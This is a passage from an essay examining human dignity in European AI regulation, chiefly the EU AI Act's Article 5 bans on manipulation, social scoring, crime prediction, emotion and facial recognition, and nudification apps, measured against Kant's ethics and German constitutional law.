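Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, gives the guidelines a more modest role in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), presenting them as part of "a continuous journey towards an appropriate governance framework for AI". The Commission had also asked for policy recommendations, and the group had written in the draft that the guidelines were no substitute for regulation. The group's later work partly supports this defence. Metzinger was right that the guidelines drew no firm lines, but two months later,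 in June 2019, the same experts recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals with AI.

### Cars that cannot avoid a crash

German lawyers had applied dignity to AI before the Commission's group first met. In June 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the federal transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission, and Hilgendorf was a member.

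When a car can no longer avoid an accident, Rule 9 forbids its software to choose between people by age, sex or health, or to offset victims against one another. The commission connected this to the judgment on hijacked aircraft and held that nobody may sacrifice one person to save several others. Yet under the same rule, general programming that reduces the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

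The commission resolves the apparent conflict between what the first half forbids and what the second half allows by looking at when the decision is made. A minister who orders pilots to shoot down a plane knows who will die, whereas a programmer does not know who will be in the car's path years later. If the software lowers the risk for every road user equally, it is in the interest of each of them beforehand, including those it later harms. This is a good Kantian argument, because everyone on the road could share the programmer's end.

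But it comes close to the presumed consent that the constitutional judges had called a preposterous fiction. Air passengers would also be safer on average if the state shot down hijacked planes that terrorists meant to crash into crowded airports. The commission reduced this problem by adding that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. So a car may not swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian to save its five occupants. The members did not fully agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and it can save only some of them, and they asked for more research.

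### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, took dignity into international law. Its foreign ministers agreed in May 2019 to study a legal framework for AI (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). The resulting Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it that day. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by member states of the Council.

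Article 7 obliges each party to adopt or maintain measures to respect "human dignity and individual autonomy" wherever AI systems are developed and used. According to the explanatory report, this means that people should not be reduced to mere data points. The report also warns against presenting AI systems as human in ways that interfere with dignity, a point that neither Kant nor the German courts had reason to consider. It calls autonomy one aspect of dignity and explains it as the ability to make choices and decisions without coercion, so here too autonomy means freedom of choice. States have considerable freedom in how they comply, especially in regulating private companies, where they may use measures other than the treaty's own principles.

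### Is dignity too vague for AI ethics?

The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that dignity was a useless concept in medical ethics, because it meant no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. The guidelines provide some support for her argument. The Commission's summary of the seven requirements does not use the word "dignity", and an engineer could meet all seven by thinking about consent, privacy, fairness and safety.

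In 2019 Amanda Sharkey, a British researcher in robot ethics, raised a related difficulty about autonomous weapons. Campaigners often say that a machine which kills people violates their dignity. Sharkey accepts that this is true in some senses, but points out that it is also true of other weapons, and that people mean several things by "dignity". She advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone. McCrudden similarly worries that because dignity seems so open to manipulation, it can increase judges' discretion when it ought to guide them.

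One reply, from Dürig, is that people can agree on what violates dignity without agreeing on a definition. The final guidelines take this approach by naming violations such as being "scored" or "herded", which give a developer more guidance than "intrinsic worth" does. However, this helps only in clear cases. In Omega, one country banned a game as an affront to dignity while another allowed it as harmless fun.

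A better reply to Macklin's claim that dignity adds nothing to autonomy is that the two sometimes give different answers. The asylum seeker who offers a film of himself has made a choice, so autonomy gives officials no obvious reason to refuse it, but dignity does, because a state that accepts such films puts pressure on the next applicant to make one. Dignity is also the only item on the guidelines' list that the group named as one that must not be weighed against other considerations. If dignity added nothing to autonomy, the group could have written "autonomy" instead, and the ban on trade-offs would then have covered every choice that anyone wants to make.

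## Which AI practices does the EU AI Act ban in the name of dignity, and would Kant's reasons support the bans?

In 2019 the Expert Group described state scoring of citizens as a concern. Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids some forms of it, along with nine other practices. Companies that break the article face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which adopted the Act, gave human dignity as a reason for the bans. Kant's reasons would support most of them, but often with different limits.

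### How Article 5 works

The Act sorts AI systems by risk and imposes few or no duties on many of them. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who receives public benefits, must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Article 5 bans practices whose risks the lawmakers considered unacceptable. Generally, nobody may place an AI system on the EU market, put it into service there or use it for these practices.

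In 2021 the Commission proposed banning four practices: manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring and live facial recognition by the police. According to García Majado's *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, the Parliament added four more, including crime prediction and emotion recognition. These eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and a 2026 amendment added two more.

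García Majado calls a ban "absolute" if it applies whatever effect the system has, and "relative" if it applies only when the system has a certain effect or purpose. The bans on crime prediction and emotion recognition are absolute in this sense, and those on manipulation and social scoring are relative. "Absolute" has a weaker meaning here than in German constitutional law, because even the absolute bans have exceptions.

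The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the article. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur points out in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment.

### Where the recitals mention dignity

Recitals 27 to 44 set out the lawmakers' reasons. Recital 27 repeats the Expert Group's idea of AI as a tool that serves people and respects their dignity and autonomy. In Recital 28, the lawmakers reject manipulative, exploitative and social control practices as contrary to "respect for human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law", and to rights in the EU Charter. Dignity comes first in the list, but the recital does not specify which practices violate it or how.

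The lawmakers cite dignity as a general reason for all the bans, but they rely on it specifically for only one of the original eight, the ban on social scoring. In recital 31, they warn that scoring may violate "the right to dignity and non-discrimination". They object to manipulation because it undermines autonomy and free choice, to live facial recognition because it intrudes on private life and discourages people from assembling, and to crime prediction because of the presumption of innocence. For emotion recognition, they cite poor reliability and the power of employers and schools.

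### Manipulation and "significant harm"

The ban on manipulation covers only systems that use techniques people cannot perceive, or deliberately manipulative or deceptive ones. The techniques must also seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and lead that person to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, because the effect is enough.

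Suppose a chatbot in a budgeting app falsely tells a user that her bank will close her account at midnight unless she moves her savings into a certain fund. She moves them, which she would not otherwise have done. The fund is sound and pays better interest than the bank did, so she suffers no significant harm. Article 5 therefore does not apply, though consumer law might.

Under Kant's formula of humanity, the company has wronged her, just as the borrower who makes a false promise wrongs the lender. The wrong doesn't depend on the outcome. The borrower would still have wronged the lender if he had unexpectedly come into money and repaid the loan.

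Kant's theory of law is more lenient about lying than his ethics. In the Doctrine of Right (6:238), he holds that people may legally tell others untruths, because listeners can decide whether to believe them. A lie becomes a legal wrong only if it directly infringes someone's right, as when a man falsely claims that there was a contract so that he can take another's property. A Kantian lawyer could therefore defend something like the harm condition, which keeps the state out of ordinary sales talk.

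But this defence does not work for subliminal techniques. Kant tolerates lies because the listener can doubt or check them, as the user of the budgeting app could have done by ringing her bank. People cannot doubt or check a stimulus they do not perceive, so Kant's theory of law would support a ban on subliminal manipulation without any proof of harm.

### A welfare office that scores claimants

Article 5(1)(c) bans systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. The Commission's draft applied only to public authorities. The final version also applies to companies, as Kant's command does. García Majado notes that an employer may still score workers on data from their jobs, as long as this does not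 lead to disproportionate treatment.

A welfare office might give every claimant a fraud score and update it each month from her benefit file, electricity use and social media posts. If the score passed a threshold, the office would suspend her payments until she proved that her claim was honest, but it would not tell her what had raised the score.

Kant's formula allows the office to check her claim. She can share the aim of paying benefits only to people entitled to them, so the check does not treat her merely as a means. The suspension is harder to defend. The office stops her money because she resembles people who cheated, and it hides its reasons, so she cannot answer them. Like the lender, she cannot agree to terms that the other side conceals.

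Under the object formula, a German court would probably ask whether the office was cataloguing her whole personality, and combining three sources of data may not amount to that. The office also shows no obvious contempt for her. Judging by the Constitutional Court's 2023 ruling on police software, the judges would be more likely to find the scheme disproportionate than to find that it violated her dignity.

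The suspension is most clearly illegal under Article 5(1)(c), however much money the scheme saves, because the office scores her behaviour over time and her posts have nothing to do with her claim. In a similar example from the Commission's guidelines, a welfare agency may not estimate the risk of fraud from facts with no apparent bearing on it, such as a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media, but it may use relevant data that it has collected lawfully.

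If the office stops using the posts and the electricity data, the legal answer and Kant's differ. The legality of the suspension depends on whether it is justified and proportionate, and the office can cite its losses from fraud. The Act's rules for high-risk systems would probably require human oversight, but they will not apply to systems of this kind until December 2027. Kant's objection remains, because the claimant still does not know what she has to answer. It would disappear if a high score only led an official to ring her, explain the problem and ask for a missing payslip.

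### Crime prediction

The Act forbids systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Recital 42 says that people should always be judged on what they have actually done, not on their nationality, debts or type of car.

Kant's reasons strongly support this ban. He counts being "beyond reproach" as part of the innate right to freedom, because a person who has not yet done anything affecting others' rights has wronged nobody (6:237–238). He also insists that a court must find someone guilty before anyone considers what use the punishment might have (6:331). The wrong lies in treating a predicted crime as if the person had already committed it, not in the prediction itself. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:99), Kant says that if we knew enough about a person's character and circumstances, we could calculate their conduct as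 surely as an eclipse and still call them free.

However, the word "solely" leaves a large gap in the ban. As García Majado explains, police may use a profile if the system also uses other factors, and they may predict where crimes will occur. The Parliament had wanted to forbid predictions based on a person's location or past offences too, but several member states were already using such tools. On Kant's reasoning, an extra factor helps justify a prediction only if it concerns something the person has done. A burglar's record passes that test, but it is evidence of a past burglary for which a court has already punished him.

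### Emotion recognition and live facial recognition

Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. In recital 44, the lawmakers argue that these systems are unreliable because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that workers and pupils are in a weak position. García Majado objects that both points apply equally to migration and policing, where the Parliament had also wanted a ban.

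The argument that emotion recognition is unreliable is not Kantian. It would no longer apply to a system that read emotions perfectly, although such a system would leave a worker even less able to keep her feelings to herself. The argument about power is closer to Kant, because an employee often lacks the freedom to refuse that a lender has in an honest loan. An asylum seeker facing a border official has even less power, so Kant's reasons would not limit the ban to work and school. They do support the safety exception, since a crane operator can share the aim of preventing accidents.

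The rule on live facial recognition is narrower. It bans only police use of these systems in publicly accessible places, not their sale. Police may still use them to search for missing people and victims of trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. They generally need permission from a court or an independent authority first. The ban doesn't cover private companies, but other laws may stop them. For example, the Spanish data protection authority penalised the supermarket chain Mercadona for using facial recognition to keep out people with restraining orders.

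In recital 33, the lawmakers justify the exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition by a public interest that "outweighs the risks". This justification would fail if the technology always violated dignity, because Kant holds that dignity has no equivalent and so cannot be outweighed. But the technology probably doesn't always violate dignity. When the system scans everyone in a square to find a kidnapped child, everyone there can share that aim. The fear of constant surveillance, which the lawmakers stress, concerns Kant's right to freedom more than dignity, and that right has limits that dignity lacks.

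### The ban on nudification

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is mainly a package to simplify the AI Act, but it also added two bans to Article 5. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Nudification apps turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude images. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, including entirely synthetic material.

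Recital 11 describes intimate material made without consent as sexual violence, particularly against women, and lists the victims' dignity among the things at risk. The ban covering this material, point (ba), fits Kant's formula best. Whoever makes such a picture uses a woman for a purpose she has had no chance to share. The plan also depends on her, because the law covers only identifiable people. The presence of the passengers on the hijacked aircraft, by contrast, contributed nothing to the rescue. Point (ba) does not require significant harm, so it applies even if she never learns that the picture exists.

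The rules for providers look less absolute. A company may not sell a system intended for making this material. If the system has another purpose but can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material, the company needs "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, such as filters and training the model to refuse. According to recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. A company can therefore obey the law even if its system sometimes produces such an image.

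This need not mean that dignity can be traded for other goods, because Kant too is stricter about using people than about protecting them from others. The new rules make roughly the same distinction. A business that deliberately makes the pictures, or sells a tool for making them, cannot defend itself by arguing that its safeguards were reasonable. Only a provider whose tool has another purpose can use that defence, and it must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report.

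In recital 14, the lawmakers defend the bans as proportionate limits on freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. As in the Omega case, a measure that protects dignity must itself be proportionate. The lawmakers also defend the ban as narrow, but it leaves out some victims because it does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible nudes, which can humiliate a person too. Kant condemns ridicule as a failure of respect (6:467), but he counts such respect among the duties of virtue, not of law.

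Consent lifts the ban on intimate images of adults if it is freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. The judges in the German peep-show case would have objected that nobody can waive dignity. For Kant, the lender's agreement to an honest loan is part of the reason there is no wrong to excuse. The same could be true of an actor's agreement to a digital nude scene. But Kant thought that people who have sex outside marriage make themselves into things, even if both agree (6:278), so he would hardly have approved of the scene. A modern Kantian can reject his view of sex and accept the consent rule. Consent makes no difference for child sexual abuse material, although the police may handle it in investigations and testers may check whether a system produces it.

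The Act's larger departure from Kant is in who must obey it. The ban on use applies to "deployers", which the Act defines to exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A schoolboy who makes a nude picture of a classmate with an AI app on his phone does not break Article 5, though the company that supplied the app may. Kant's command applies first of all to the boy, but the lawmakers leave his conduct to criminal law and to national rules on privacy and dignity.

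The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines for the new bans until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

### Is the Act's language Kantian?

Hasib and Eko (2026), in *Between Duty and Discipline*, compared the AI Act with a United Nations report on governing AI. They coded both documents line by line, using themes drawn up in advance from Kantian ethics and from Michel Foucault's work on how institutions steer people's behaviour. They conclude that the documents use Kantian language about dignity and autonomy but rely on administrative means, such as classifying people and estimating risks. They also point out that the EU based the Act on its power to regulate the internal market, which in their view turns rights into conditions for selling a product.

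Their finding about Kantian language depends on what they counted as Kantian. Their themes include transparency, accountability and human oversight, which a utilitarian could also want, and they acknowledge that the first two fit both sets. They treat recital 28 as a Kantian commitment although it does not mention ends, means or self-legislation. Their contrast between moral duty and administration is also less damaging than they suggest, because Kant's theory of law deals only with outward conduct and does not require people to obey from duty. They are more convincing when they criticise the Act for letting most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, since that leaves judgments about people's rights to the companies that profit from the systems.

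Albayrakoglu and Aydin (2026), in *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics*, compared the Act's language by computer with encyclopedia articles on three ethical theories: virtue ethics, consequentialism (which judges actions by their results) and deontology (the ethics of duties, which includes Kant's). Eight language models turned every sentence of the articles and the Act into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers averaged the vectors for each text and calculated the cosine of the angle between the averages, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

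In all eight models, deontology was closer than consequentialism or virtue ethics to both the recitals and the articles of the Act. In one model, deontology's similarity to the recitals was 0.44, compared with 0.36 for consequentialism and 0.35 for virtue ethics. The recitals were closer than the articles to all three theories.

The ranking is consistent, but its meaning is unclear because deontology is about duties and prohibitions, and so is almost any law. Albayrakoglu and Aydin raise this problem and call for a comparison with other legislation. Without one, we can't tell whether an unrelated law, such as a regulation on fishing quotas, would score just as high. In the same model, even the two least similar theories had a similarity of 0.77, far above any theory's similarity to the Act, so the articles on the theories mainly resemble one another. The method can show that texts share vocabulary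 and subject matter, but not that lawmakers took an idea from Kant or that a condition such as "significant harm" fits his reasons.

### Can a law based on risk protect dignity?

*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) examines the Commission's draft of the Act and argues that nobody has worked out criteria for measuring risks to dignity. Regulators would have to decide what the object formula means for an algorithm, when consent counts and what amounts to humiliation. These are moral choices, and a company or a technical committee may end up making them without a democratic mandate.

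Article 5 partly avoids the problem by naming the banned practices, but the problem remains for high-risk systems, whose providers must assess risks to fundamental rights. Orwat and colleagues propose that the law say in advance when automated decisions are forbidden. It could forbid them when nobody can explain the criteria to the people affected, or when a decision concerns something essential to a decent life. Either rule would deal with the welfare office's secret scores better than a proportionality test does.

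There is still a good case for a law based on risk. People often cannot tell how a system reached a decision about them, so a right to sue afterwards does not help them much, while duties that apply before a product goes on sale can prevent the harm. García Majado adds that more bans do not necessarily mean better protection, since AI can also serve people's rights, for instance in healthcare. Kant's formula supports this view, since it forbids only using people merely as means. A hospital that uses AI to sort patients by urgency needs an accurate system and a doctor who can overrule it rather than a ban. The approach goes wrong when lawmakers make the size of the harm part of the definition of a forbidden practice, as they did with manipulation.

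The bans also allow European companies to sell forbidden systems abroad, as long as nobody uses the systems' results in the EU. The digital rights network EDRi has criticised this gap. García Majado mentions a French firm that sold facial recognition to the police in Shanghai, and a Dutch firm that sold software for analysing facial expressions to China's Ministry of Public Security. Even inside the EU, these sales would not necessarily break Article 5, because it restricts the use of live facial recognition but not its sale, and bans emotion recognition only at work and in education. Selling social scoring software to a foreign government would be a clearer example of the gap.

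The Parliament tried to close the gap by proposing that systems with unacceptable uses in the EU should count as unacceptable elsewhere too, and that companies based in the EU should not export them. The other negotiators refused. Kant's reasons don't support that refusal, because a person in Shanghai has the same dignity as a person in Berlin, and the proposal would have bound only EU companies.
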